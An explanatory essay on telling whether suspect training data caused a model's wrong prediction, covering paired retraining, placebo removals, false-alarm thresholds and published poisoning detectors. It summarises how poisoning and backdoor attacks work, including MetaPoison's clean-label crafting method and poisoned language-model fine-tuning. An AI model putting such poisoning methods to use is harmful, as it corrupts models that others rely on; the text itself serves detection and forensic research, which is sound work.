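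Randomness in GPU computation used to make it nearly impossible to repeat a training run exactly. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), Morin and Willetts fixed three seeds and still got varying results from the same GPU system. They also trained image classifiers with the same seed and with different seeds, and *Engineering the Neural Automatic Passenger Counter* (2022) reports that the GPU alone accounted for about 74% of the spread in test accuracy and more than 87% of the spread in test loss. The 2022 paper adds that newer software had by then made deterministic training on GPUs possible.

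Deterministic settings can slow training, and they are not on by default everywhere. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes 1,000 training runs of a small network on one machine with the same random numbers. The runs reached similar losses but ended with 1,000 different sets of weights. With deterministic operations, a run took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18. Running a trained model can also introduce variation, so the team should keep the deterministic settings on when it records the target's output.

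The settings also work only within one type of GPU. Different types divide up the same sum differently, and *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) shows that models trained on two types can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions. Both runs in a pair should therefore use the same type of GPU, preferably the one that trained the deployed model.

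If the developer trained the deployed model without deterministic settings, retraining with the same seed may give log-odds of 1.1 or 2.3 instead of 1.6. The team can still measure the average effect, but it cannot recreate the deployed model's training run with only the suspected data removed. By retraining several times with the same seed, the team can measure how much of the variation comes from the hardware.

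### Which output to compare

The team could compare the two models' labels, their confidence, their loss or their log-odds.

Users saw the label, but it can stay the same while the log-odds fall a long way. Similarly, *Reproducible by Seed?*, an earlier paper on language models, found that word probabilities revealed differences between runs even when the generated text stayed the same.

Confidence retains more detail but saturates, so it barely moves once it is close to 0 or 1. A small change in the log-odds changes the probability p by p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. Raising a photo's log-odds by 2.0 raises its confidence from 0.31 to 0.77 if the log-odds started at −0.8, but only from 0.993 to 0.999 if they started at 5.0.

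The loss saturates at one end only, and which end depends on the label used to calculate it:

| Confidence in "dog" | Log-odds of "dog" | Loss if the label is "dog" | Loss if the label is "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |

When the model's confidence in "dog" falls from 0.9999 to 0.99, the log-odds fall by 4.6, about as much as when confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.50. The loss for "bird", the correct label in the invented example, also falls by 4.6. Yet confidence drops by less than one percentage point, and the loss for "dog" rises by just 0.01. Removing the suspect set might produce this result if it is one of two sources of poison. The model would stay confident in the wrong label, and the suspects' large contribution would be visible only in the log-odds or the loss for the correct label.

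Another reason to prefer log-odds is that, in the two-class linear model, each training step adds an amount to the target's log-odds. Large networks follow this only approximately, but two pairs that each show a log-odds difference of 2.0 are still more likely to reflect similar effects of the data than two pairs with equal differences in probability.

Log-odds can be hard to calculate from extreme probabilities. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability above about 0.99999997 rounds to exactly 1, which makes the log-odds infinite. In a log file that stores two decimals, much lower probabilities also round to 1.00. Saving the raw scores avoids both problems because the team can calculate the log-odds directly from them.

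With more than two classes, the log-odds for "dog" compare "dog" with all the other classes combined. A model that assigns 0.40 to "dog", 0.35 to "bird" and 0.25 to "cat" predicts "dog", even though the log-odds for "dog" are −0.4. An investigator can instead subtract the highest other score from the "dog" score, which gives a number that is positive when the model predicts "dog" and negative when it predicts another class.

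For a language model, investigators must also choose which part of the response to measure, because averaging the loss over a whole response can hide a change in the one word that matters. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions after giving some training examples wrong answers and others explanations that belonged to different questions. They then ranked the training examples by estimated influence on the model's output, and scored how well each ranking put the corrupted examples first, with 1 as a perfect score. For the wrong-answer examples, the rankings scored between 0.64 and 0.94 when the output was measured by the answer alone, but only between 0.11 and 0.13 when it was measured by the loss on the explanation. For the mismatched explanations, the loss on the explanation worked better, with one method scoring 0.60 using that loss and 0.24 using the answer's lead over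 the next-best choice.

### Eight pairs of runs

In the invented example, the team trains eight pairs and records the target's log-odds for "dog". Seed 1 is the deployed model's seed.

| Seed | With the suspect set | Without it | Difference | Label with → without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | −1.0 | 2.6 | dog → bird |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | dog → dog |
| 3 | 2.1 | −0.6 | 2.7 | dog → bird |
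| 4 | 1.2 | −1.4 | 2.6 | dog → bird |
| 5 | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.8 | bird → bird |
| 6 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 2.0 | dog → bird |
| 7 | 0.7 | −1.5 | 2.2 | dog → bird |
| 8 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 2.4 | dog → bird |
| Mean | 1.2 | −0.8 | 2.0 | |

The eight differences average 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and all have the same sign. The model labels the target "dog" in seven of the eight runs with the suspect set and in one of the eight without it. In six pairs, leaving out the suspect set changes the label from "dog" to "bird". In the other two pairs, which have the smallest differences, the label is the same with or without the suspect set. It is "dog" at seed 2 and "bird" at seed 5.

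The mean of 2.0 estimates the average effect. The best evidence about the deployed model is the pair that shares its seed, where the log-odds fall by 2.6 and the label returns to "bird". But that pair is only one observation, and part of the drop could be drift that removing any other fifty images would also have caused. The team also needs a threshold that accounts for false alarms before blaming the suspect set.

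The shared seeds help a little here. Without pairing, the variance of the difference would be the sum of the variances of the two columns, 0.58 and 0.34. Pairing subtracts twice their covariance:

Var(with − without) = 0.58 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.14 ≈ 0.65

Pairing the runs lowers the standard deviation of the difference from 0.96 to 0.81. With unrelated seeds, the team would have needed eleven or twelve runs of each kind instead of eight to estimate the mean equally well. The gain is modest because the correlation between the columns is only about 0.3. If drift had removed all similarity between the runs, pairing would not have improved the precision, but it would not have biased the result.

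Every comparison depends on the deployed model's seed if we train only the eight models without the suspects and compare them all with the deployed model. This halves the training compute, but the result can vary widely. The difference is 1.6 − (−0.8) = 2.4 in this case, but it would have been 2.9 if the deployed model had used seed 3, and only 0.5 with seed 5. The same problem arises in unlearning. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) combines 75 training seeds with ten repeats of the unlearning step for each, and finds that the results can depend heavily on the training seed, which repeating only the unlearning step would not reveal.

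With smaller suspect sets, differences between seeds can hide the effect completely. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) calculated leave-one-out effects for 200 test examples, then recalculated them after changing the starting weights, the data order or the batch size. The average correlation between the old and new effects never exceeded 0.15. If two paired runs differ only by a single ordinary training example, repeating the comparison may therefore confirm almost nothing they showed.

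### One target, 216 models

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) introduced a clean-label attack that makes small changes to the colours and pixels of training photos. The researchers simulated two training steps at a time on 24 partly trained networks, each adjustment to the photos being chosen so that those steps pushed the target towards the wrong label. They used many networks at different stages of training so that the poison would not work only on one set of weights.

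They then chose one CIFAR-10 test photo of a bird as the target and trained 72 networks at each of three levels of poison: none, 0.5% of the training data (250 altered dog photos) and 5% (2,500). The networks at each level had different seeds. For the target photo, they tracked a loss that is negative when the network labels the bird "dog" and positive otherwise. This loss behaves like the log-odds for "dog" with the sign reversed.

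| Poison in the training data | Target's loss at the end of training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | all above zero, around 12 | never "dog" |
| 0.5% | around zero, on both sides | "dog" for some seeds |
| 5% | all below zero, around −6 | always "dog" |

All 216 networks started at about the same loss on the target, and the three groups separated during training. The accuracy curves, however, looked the same at all three levels, both on the training data and on other photos, where accuracy settled at about 80%.

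At 5%, the difference is so clear that a single pair of runs would have been enough to show it. At 0.5%, two investigators who each trained one poisoned model and checked only the predicted label could reach opposite conclusions about the same 250 photos. Comparing the loss would avoid this error, because values near zero, whether positive or negative, are still far below the clean networks' 12.

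Huang and colleagues also checked whether the variation came from the poison. They created six sets of 500 poisoned dog photos, each with a different seed, and trained 300 networks on each set. The six histograms of the target's loss were almost identical, each centred near zero. Every set produced about the same mix of successes and failures, so the attack's success depended on the seed of the victim's training run rather than the quality of the poison set.

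Unlike investigators in real cases, the researchers had made the poison themselves, so they knew which photos to restore and which bird to look at. They also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, which hid its training settings from users, by uploading poisoned data and training 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. With 0.5% poison, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded. An investigator using such a service can't control the seeds and so can't pair the runs, but can still compare a group of models trained with the suspect set to a group trained without it.

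### When the data change the spread

The usual way to compare the two groups is by their averages, but poison could make a model misbehave without shifting the average. Suppose, in another invented example, that a photo's log-odds for "dog" average −1.0 over many seeds, both with and without some suspect set, but that the standard deviation is 2.0 with the set and 0.5 without it. If both groups follow a normal distribution, about 31% of the models trained with the set mislabel the photo "dog", compared with 2% of the others. The suspect set makes the mistake more than thirteen times as common, even though its average effect is zero.

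Mlodozeniec and colleagues developed distributional training data attribution to detect such changes. They treat training as drawing one model at random from a distribution that depends on the data, and define the influence of an example as the difference between the distributions of outputs with it and without it. Write X for the output of a model trained with the suspect set and Y for the output of one trained without it. Three of the possible ways to measure the difference, applied to the eight-seed table, give:

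| Measure | Definition | Eight-seed example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean influence | E(X) − E(Y) | 2.0 |
| Variance increase influence | Var(Y) − Var(X) | −0.24 |
| Wasserstein influence | typical distance between X and Y after matching them by rank | 2.03 |

To calculate the Wasserstein influence, the team sorts each column from lowest to highest, pairs the values by rank, and takes the square root of the average squared gap. A change in the mean, spread or shape of the distribution makes the result larger. Here it is barely above the mean influence, so the suspect set mostly moves the whole distribution towards "dog". The variance is slightly lower without the suspect set, but eight runs are far too few to show that this is more than chance.

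In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the training point with the largest mean influence was not the one with the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing the point with the largest Wasserstein influence moved the average prediction only modestly but sharply increased the disagreement between runs. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used estimates that required no retraining to pick training examples whose removal should reduce the variance of an output while hardly changing its mean. Models retrained without those examples behaved as predicted.

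They also tested how much the choice of measure matters in general. For each of two data sets, they made 20 smaller versions by leaving out a random 10% of the examples, trained 50 models on each version, and ranked the 20 removals by influence. On MNIST, the rankings by mean and by Wasserstein influence shared 54% of their top tenth, while those by mean and by variance shared 11%. On the other data set, which covers the strength of concrete, the figures were 47% and 8%. Two unrelated rankings would share 10% on average, so knowing which data shift the mean barely helps to predict which data change the variance. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since 50 runs determine a variance only to within about 20%, and the top tenth of 20 removals is only two.

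The distributional view also suggests why leave-one-out results agree poorly. Removing one example from a large data set shifts the distribution too slightly for a handful of runs to reveal. On the concrete data, Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared the average outputs after removing single examples with the averages their method predicted. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs and approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of seeds. They chose the seeds independently for the original and retrained models, so enough runs can make up for the lack of pairing.

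Even knowing both distributions perfectly is not enough to determine the effect on the deployed model. If the results of the comparison runs for seeds 1 and 2 in the table had been swapped, giving 0.2 for seed 1 and −1.0 for seed 2, the two columns would contain the same numbers and all three measures of influence would be unchanged. But the deployed model would then have labelled the bird "dog" even without the fifty images.

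## Choosing the threshold for a verdict

In the invented example, the suspect set's average effect across the eight pairs of runs was 2.0. Before blaming the fifty images, the team needs to choose a threshold, a difference in log-odds too large to attribute to chance. With any threshold, the team could blame a suspect set that had no effect (a false alarm) or clear one that had an effect (a miss). A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and misses more common.

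Statisticians treat the choice as a hypothesis test. They start from a null hypothesis, usually that nothing unusual happened, and calculate the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if that hypothesis were true. If this probability, the p-value, falls below a limit they set in advance, they reject the null hypothesis. The limit is the false alarm rate, so a test with a 5% limit wrongly rejects one true null hypothesis in twenty.

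### Two null hypotheses

"Nothing unusual happened" can mean two things here:

- No effect: the target's output follows the same distribution with the suspect set as without it.
- Nothing special: the suspect set changed the output no more than any other fifty examples of the same class would have done.

A sign-flip test checks the hypothesis that the suspect training data had no effect, in which case each of the eight differences was as likely to be negative as positive. The team can flip the signs in all 2⁸ = 256 combinations and count how many give a total at least as large as the real one. All eight differences are positive, so only the original combination reaches that total, and the p-value is 1/256, or 0.4%. With four pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 6.25%, so a test at the 5% level needs at least five pairs.

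One of the eight pairs is biased because it includes the deployed model. The team is investigating that model because it labelled the photo "dog", so its log-odds were bound to be high. Leaving out this pair gives 1/128, which is still well below 5%.

Rejecting "no effect" establishes little, however, because almost any fifty images have some effect on almost any prediction, and with enough pairs the test will detect even a tiny one. To blame these fifty in particular, the team also has to reject "nothing special".

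### Placebo removals

For comparison, the team removes fifty ordinary images instead of the suspects, retrains, and records the difference in the same way. It should draw a new random set of fifty for each seed, so that the results reflect variation between sets of images as well as between training runs. These placebo images should resemble the suspects in everything except what makes them suspicious. If the suspects carry the label "dog" and came from one camera, removing dog photos from other cameras would not show whether the tampering or the camera made the difference.

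Suppose the differences from placebo removals in the invented example are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Then 5% of them exceed 1.645 × 0.8 ≈ 1.3, so a threshold of 1.3 for a single pair gives a false alarm rate of 5%. If the suspects' true average effect is 2.0, with the same standard deviation, a single pair exceeds the threshold about 80% of the time. In the eight-seed table, six pairs exceed it.

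Averaging n pairs divides the standard deviation by √n, which lowers the threshold and the miss rate together:

| Pairs averaged | Threshold at a 5% false alarm rate | Misses if the true effect is 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.93 | 3% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.04% |

Detecting a smaller effect takes many more runs. To keep the miss rate at 10% with the same false alarm rate, the team would need six pairs to detect an average effect of 1.0 and 22 pairs to detect one of 0.5.

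These figures assume that the team knows the placebo distribution exactly. If the team must estimate the mean and standard deviation from only eight placebo differences, the threshold for a single pair rises from 1.3 to about 1.6.

The threshold also has to be specific to this one photo. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, explain why in a related setting, where someone wants to prove that a model trained on their data. They imagine a disputed example that the model never trained on, whose loss is 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half. Every other unseen example always has a loss of 1. A rule that takes any loss below 0.5 as proof of training would raise no false alarms on the other examples, but it would be wrong half the time about the disputed one. Similarly, an investigator can't calibrate the threshold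 by checking how much other photos' outputs changed, because a borderline photo's output may vary far more than theirs.

The pair at the deployed model's seed differed by 2.6, but the deployed model's log-odds of 1.6 are 0.4 above the average for the eight runs with the suspect set, so even a placebo removal might lower them a little. The team can allow for this by removing 19 different placebo sets at that seed. If removing the suspects lowers the log-odds more than any of the 19 placebo removals, the p-value for the hypothesis that the suspect set is nothing special is 1/20. Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend a similar ranking for proving that a model was trained on particular data. If the data's owner picked the published version at random from a set of alternatives 𝒳, then a rule that requires the published version to rank among the top k has a false alarm rate of at most k/|𝒳|. The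 ranking does not require a normal distribution, but a false alarm rate of 1% requires 99 placebo runs, and 0.1% requires 999.

### Suspects chosen for their effect

Random placebo sets are a fair comparison only if the team did not pick the suspects for their effect on the target. Suppose someone tried 1,000 harmless sets of fifty images, with one pair of runs for each, and reported only the largest difference. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.8, the largest would average about 2.6, the same as the suspects' difference at the deployed seed.

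Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, solve this problem for linear regression. Their null hypothesis is that the influence of the most influential set reflects ordinary sampling variation. The largest of many values follows a different distribution from a typical value, and they show that it takes one of two forms. If the set's size stays fixed while the data grow, and the data contain occasional extreme values, the maximum follows a Fréchet distribution, in which very large influence is not especially rare. With milder data, or with sets that grow slowly along with the data, it follows a Gumbel distribution, whose tail shrinks much faster. The test sets the suspect set aside, splits the remaining data into blocks and finds the most influential set in each. It then fits the distribution to these maxima and calculates how often a maximum would exceed the observed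 influence. For the Gumbel distribution, the test can also correct for a block having fewer sets to choose from than the full data.

No such formula exists for neural networks. The closest equivalent is to repeat the whole search on trusted data and use the sets of training examples it finds as placebos.

### f-influence

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, define influence in terms of a hypothesis test. They imagine many training runs, some on the full data D and some on D without a subset S. An observer sees one output from a run, such as the loss on the target, and guesses which kind of run it came from. The easier it is to guess correctly, the more influence S has.

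The null hypothesis is that the model was trained on D, which includes the suspect set S. So α is the probability of deciding that S was absent when it was present, and β is the probability of deciding that it was present when it was absent. Neither is the rate at which an investigator would wrongly blame S. If S has no effect, runs with and without it look identical, and β equals 1 − α. A verdict therefore also needs a threshold for how far β must be from 1 − α. An investigator could use placebo sets to choose it.

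Let P be the distribution of the output with S and Q the distribution without it. The trade-off curve gives, for each α, the lowest β that any decision rule φ can achieve:

T(P, Q)(α) = inf {β_φ : α_φ ≤ α}

If P and Q are normal distributions with equal spread, a single number describes the whole curve, namely the distance between their means in standard deviations:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.64 and Φ⁻¹(0.20) is −0.84. The placebo test above has 5% false alarms and 20% misses, so the formula gives 1.64 + 0.84 ≈ 2.5, which is the effect of 2.0 divided by the standard deviation of 0.8. The sign of μ shows which way removing S moves the output.

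Panda and colleagues use μ because average effects can fail to rank examples. In their illustration, removing example d₁ always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing d₂ raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten, so the average effect is the same. Someone who retrains once should remove d₁, but someone who trains many models and keeps the best should remove d₂. The trade-off curves of the two examples cross, so neither example is more influential at every α.

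They argue that this ambiguity disappears in practice because training consists of many small steps. They prove that as influences from more steps combine, the trade-off curve approaches the normal one, much as a sum of many random quantities approaches a normal distribution. Each example then has a single μ, and examples can be ranked by it. If S has influence μ at each of k steps, its total influence is at most |μ|√k.

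The words "at most" weaken the argument because the combined curve describes an observer who sees the result of every step. An observer who sees only the finished model's output has less information, and the theorem doesn't require the curve for that output to be normal. If some seeds lead to "dog" and others to "bird", with few outputs in between, a single μ may describe that curve poorly.

### Influence from one training run

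Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of runs with and without S. Panda and colleagues estimate it from one run, using checkpoints:

1. At each checkpoint, calculate the gradient of the loss on the target.
2. Draw a random batch of other training examples, add S, and average the dot products of their gradients with the target's. This gives one "with" reading.
3. Do the same for another random batch without S, for one "without" reading.
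4. Subtract the corresponding value for an auxiliary model, trained alongside, to remove trends that both models share.
5. Slide a threshold across all the readings, calculate α, β and μ at each position, and keep the μ that is largest in size.

The main model trains on S throughout, so even the "without" readings come from a model that has learned from S. The method measures how including S in a batch changes that batch's effect on the target. It doesn't estimate what a model that had never seen S would output, which is needed to answer the but-for question.

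Keeping the largest μ across thresholds inflates the score. Suppose S is harmless and each group has 100 independent readings, one for each checkpoint in Panda and colleagues' main language-model experiments. At a fixed threshold near the middle, μ averages zero and its absolute value averages about 0.14. Across all thresholds, the largest gap between the two groups' proportions averages about 0.12, by the standard theory of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. A gap of that size corresponds to a μ of at least 0.3 at any threshold. A harmless set therefore scores at least twice as high as it would at a fixed threshold.

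The problem is worse near the ends of the range. If four "without" readings and one "with" reading lie above the threshold, μ is 0.58 because of a difference of only three readings. At more extreme thresholds, one of the proportions reaches 0 or 1 and the formula gives infinity, so any program has to exclude or cap those thresholds. If the curve were normal, every threshold would estimate the same μ, and there would be no reason to prefer the largest estimate.

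The inflation matters less for ranking examples, because it affects all of them. When Panda and colleagues gave 20% of the MNIST training digits wrong labels, their method found the mislabelled digits about as well as TracIn, an older method that adds up gradient similarities. They attribute their method's better results on poisoned instructions for the language model Llama to its sensitivity to rare, extreme readings, but chance also distorts μ most in those readings. A μ of 0.5 is therefore little evidence against a single suspect set until we know how often placebo sets reach that value in the same calculation.

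The same mistake has affected research on privacy, from which Panda and colleagues borrowed their method. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect a model. Auditors check the limit by training models with and without an example and testing how well they can tell the two apart. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) found that many auditors tried several thresholds on the same scores and reported the one that made the privacy leak look largest. Without a correction, their estimates exceeded the theoretical limit up to four times as often as their stated confidence allowed. The valid estimates were 5% to 93% smaller than the published ones.

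The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold using one part of the readings and calculate μ from the rest. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) had already recommended using a separate set of observations. It also found that auditing with μ gave about the same result at different thresholds, as expected when the normal curve fits and the sample is large.

### Screening many predictions

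A 5% false alarm rate may be tolerable for one photo, but it isn't for a large search. Suppose the team screens 10,000 predictions and poison changed 10 of them. With one pair of runs and a threshold of 1.3, the team will catch about 8 of the 10. It will also raise false alarms on 5% of the other 9,990, or about 500. Only about 8 of the 508 alarms, or 1.6%, will be correct.

The test is as accurate as before. An alarm is 16 times as likely for a poisoned prediction as for an ordinary one (80% against 5%), but ordinary predictions are 999 times as common, so most alarms are false. If the team tests a single prediction that already seems as likely as not to be poisoned, the same alarm raises that probability to 94%. It therefore helps to have a reason for suspicion that doesn't come from the model's output, such as an unfamiliar account having uploaded all fifty images.

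Screening tests are best judged by how many cases they catch when false alarms are very rare. Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) for tests of whether a model trained on a given example. Researchers had been judging those tests by average accuracy. The paper proposed comparing the proportion of true cases caught at false alarm rates of 0.1% or less, and most earlier tests did poorly by that measure.

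There are two standard ways to correct for many tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the probability of even one false alarm across 10,000 predictions at or below 5%, it allows each test a rate of 0.0005%. It works however the tests depend on one another, but it can be stricter than necessary. The other way is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k/m times the permitted share. It then raises an alarm for the first k predictions. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) adapts this approach to membership tests by scoring how well each example fits in with examples from outside the training data,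 then adjusting the results before making decisions.

In the invented example, the options work out as follows:

| False alarm rate per prediction | Pairs | Threshold | Poisoned predictions caught, of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1.3 | 8 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 1.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01% (about 10% false discoveries) | 4 | 1.5 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.0005% (Bonferroni) | 1 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
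| 0.0005% (Bonferroni) | 8 | 1.2 | 10 | 0.05 |

With only one pair of models, making the test strict enough to avoid false alarms also makes it nearly useless. More pairs solve this problem. If all 10,000 predictions concern the same suspect set, they can share the same pairs, because each pair provides a difference for every prediction. But an unlucky training run can then affect many predictions at once, so false alarms may come in clusters.

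The strictest thresholds also depend heavily on the assumption that placebo results follow a normal distribution. A false-positive rate of 0.0005% puts the threshold 4.4 standard deviations from the mean, and no team will train enough placebo models to check whether the assumption holds that far out. Ranking the suspects against placebo sets at that rate would take 199,999 placebo sets.

A single investigation can also involve many tests. A team that tries six suspect sets, three measures of the output and ten checkpoints has made 180 comparisons, even if it reports only the most striking one. The team should either name its main comparison in advance or correct for all 180.

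### Matching the threshold to the consequence

A 5% threshold isn't right for every decision. A false alarm that only leads to another pair of runs wastes some computing time. If a false alarm leads the team to drop the fifty images from the next version, it loses a little good data. If it leads the team to accuse someone, an innocent person could lose their job.

A simple calculation shows how much this should matter. Let δ be the effect that the team wants to detect, σ the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of pairs. Let k be the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. If the suspects are as likely to be guilty as not before the test, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

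c = δ/2 + (σ²/(nδ)) ln k

If guilt seems less likely than that at the start, k has to be multiplied by the odds against it. For δ = 2.0 and σ = 0.8, with invented costs, the formula gives:

| What follows an alarm | k | Threshold, one pair | Threshold, four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another pair of runs | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| Leaving the images out of the next version | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Accusing the uploader | 100 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

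With more pairs, the three thresholds move closer together, because the consequences of a wrong verdict affect them less when the evidence is strong. The suspects' average of 2.0 over eight pairs would pass all three. An accusation would still need separate evidence of intent.

Anyone who has to convince a third party should also expect challenges to the false alarm rate. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagine an investigator who tells a judge that a company trained its model on sensitive records. The membership tests they studied often flagged records that merely resembled a training record, so the company could discredit the investigator by demonstrating these false alarms. An accused uploader could similarly ask what happens when the team removes fifty untouched photos that look like the suspect ones, so the team should test such placebo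 sets before making the accusation.

Zhang, Das and colleagues conclude that an outsider can't bound the false alarm rate of an ordinary membership test on a large commercial model, because that would require retraining the model without the disputed data. A team that has the data and the code can retrain the model if it can afford to.

### Two thresholds from published tests

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) tests whether a language model has been poisoned to insert chosen content, such as a country's name, whenever it performs a certain task. The test does not identify the cause of any single response, but it shows how a threshold behaves across many models.

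The auditor compares a fine-tuned model with its base model and picks the three tasks, out of 141, on which the two models' word predictions differ most. For each task, the auditor samples 90 responses from each model and looks for a word or phrase that recurs in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appears in the base model's. If such a phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses, the test reports poisoning. Sun and colleagues chose 60% because they count an attack as successful at that rate or above, so the threshold reflects how much harm they consider worth reporting. They did not use clean models to set it.

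They then tried other thresholds on the same responses, which came from 108 poisoned versions of Llama, 108 poisoned versions of Qwen, and two groups of clean models. A report is correct if it names the poisoned task. The clean columns give the number of clean models that the test flagged in at least one of three rounds of sampling.

| Threshold | Correct reports, Llama | Correct reports, Qwen | Flagged, of 30 clean models | Flagged, of 48 clean models |
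|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 65 | 65 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 56 | 61 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 42 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 37 | 1 | 1 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 loses more than half of the correct Llama reports but hardly reduces the false alarms. The false alarms that remain come from words that clean models learned to use during fine-tuning. One clean model, fine-tuned to write sentences from tables and logical forms, used "record" in at least 89 of 90 responses, while the base model never used it. Any threshold below 89 out of 90 would still flag this model. Comparing a model with its base model can show that fine-tuning had an effect, but harmless fine-tuning has effects too. To rule out ordinary fine-tuning as the cause, the auditor would need a model fine-tuned on the same task with clean responses, which isn't available in this setting.

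When Sun and colleagues specified which task to examine, the highest score in 430 clean evaluations was 0.489. Lowering the threshold to just above that would have caught 77 of the 108 poisoned Llama models instead of 64, with no false alarms. But choosing a threshold to suit those 430 evaluations would repeat the privacy auditors' mistake, so it would need checking on new clean models. The false alarm rate for whole models is also uncertain, because one false alarm in 30 models is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 17%.

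The study also shows how testing more tasks increases false alarms. The test flagged one of the 30 clean models when the researchers examined only the three shortlisted tasks, but 21 when they examined all 141. If the tasks were independent, a false alarm rate of 0.85% per task would be enough to produce that result.

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, test individual inputs, which is closer to the question about the bird photo. Their method needs data known to be clean, because they train one model on it and another on the suspected data. For each model and each possible label, they calculate the share of reference examples that fit their own labels no better than the photo fits that label. Each model's prediction set contains every label for which this share exceeds a threshold ε. The test raises an alarm if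 the two sets have no label in common.

With clean data, each set leaves out the correct label with probability at most ε. If the two data sets are independent, both sets contain it with probability at least (1 − ε)², so the false alarm rate is at most 1 − (1 − ε)². Without independence, the limit is 2ε, which is only slightly higher. Esfandiari and colleagues tried three thresholds on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs, using a backdoor triggered by a small patch, with 0.1% of the training data poisoned.

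| Threshold ε | Theoretical limit on false alarms | CIFAR-10: misses, false alarms | GTSRB: misses, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 19% | 2.2%, 0.8% | 2.2%, 0% |
| 0.05 | 9.75% | 2.4%, 0.8% | 2.3%, 0% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 2.4%, 0.8% | 14.1%, 0% |

The threshold hardly matters on CIFAR-10 because the backdoor makes the two models confidently disagree. On the traffic signs, the strictest setting misses six times as many triggered images as the other two. The researchers also trained 100 pairs of models for Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack on a single target. The attack succeeded 35% of the time with 1.1% of the data poisoned. At ε = 0.15, the test missed 9% of cases and raised false alarms in 3%.

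In a control experiment on CIFAR-10 with no poison in the training data, the test still flagged 9.8% of the photos with the patch. The patch alone had made the clean model so unsure that its prediction set was empty, and an empty set has nothing in common with any other. Esfandiari and colleagues count these as correct detections because the photos carried the trigger, but they would be false alarms for an investigator asking whether poison in the training data changed the prediction.

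The test can also miss moderate effects. At the deployed seed in the invented example, removing the suspects lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.83 to 0.27 and changes the label. Neither model is very confident, so both prediction sets might well contain both labels, and the test would then not flag the change.

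## Why confidence alone does not establish the cause

Comparing pairs of training runs takes a lot of computing, whereas a model's confidence is available with every prediction without extra computing. There is also good reason to think that confidence carries information about poisoning.

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the model reliably links the trigger to the attacker's label. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) argued in *Confidence Matters* that the model must therefore be highly confident on poisoned training examples. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of poison. When the backdoor worked on 85% of photos with the trigger, the model's average confidence was 0.95 on the poisoned training photos and 0.92 on clean photos with the same label. With enough poison for a success rate above 95%, the gap was clear for most poisoned photos in all five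 kinds of attack they tested.

They built a detector on this observation. For each label, it picks the 50 training images the model is most confident about and the 50 it is least confident about. It then searches for a small patch that changes the model's label for most of the high-confidence images, and pastes the same patch onto the low-confidence ones. If a trigger causes the model to give the high-confidence images their label, the easiest patch to find is one that covers the trigger, and that patch has little effect on images without a trigger. If there is no trigger, the patch has to disrupt the images more, and it changes the labels in both groups. The detector was right for 16 of 17 combinations of attack and data set.

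Although effective backdoors produce high confidence, models are also confident about many ordinary images, so high confidence doesn't necessarily indicate a backdoor. When Wang and colleagues left out the patch and only compared the model's internal representations of high- and low-confidence images, they got false alarms on clean models for two of their four data sets. The clean model for traffic signs had an anomaly score of 27.4, about twice that of the backdoored one. The detector worked because it tested how the model responded to changed images, instead of only reading its confidence.

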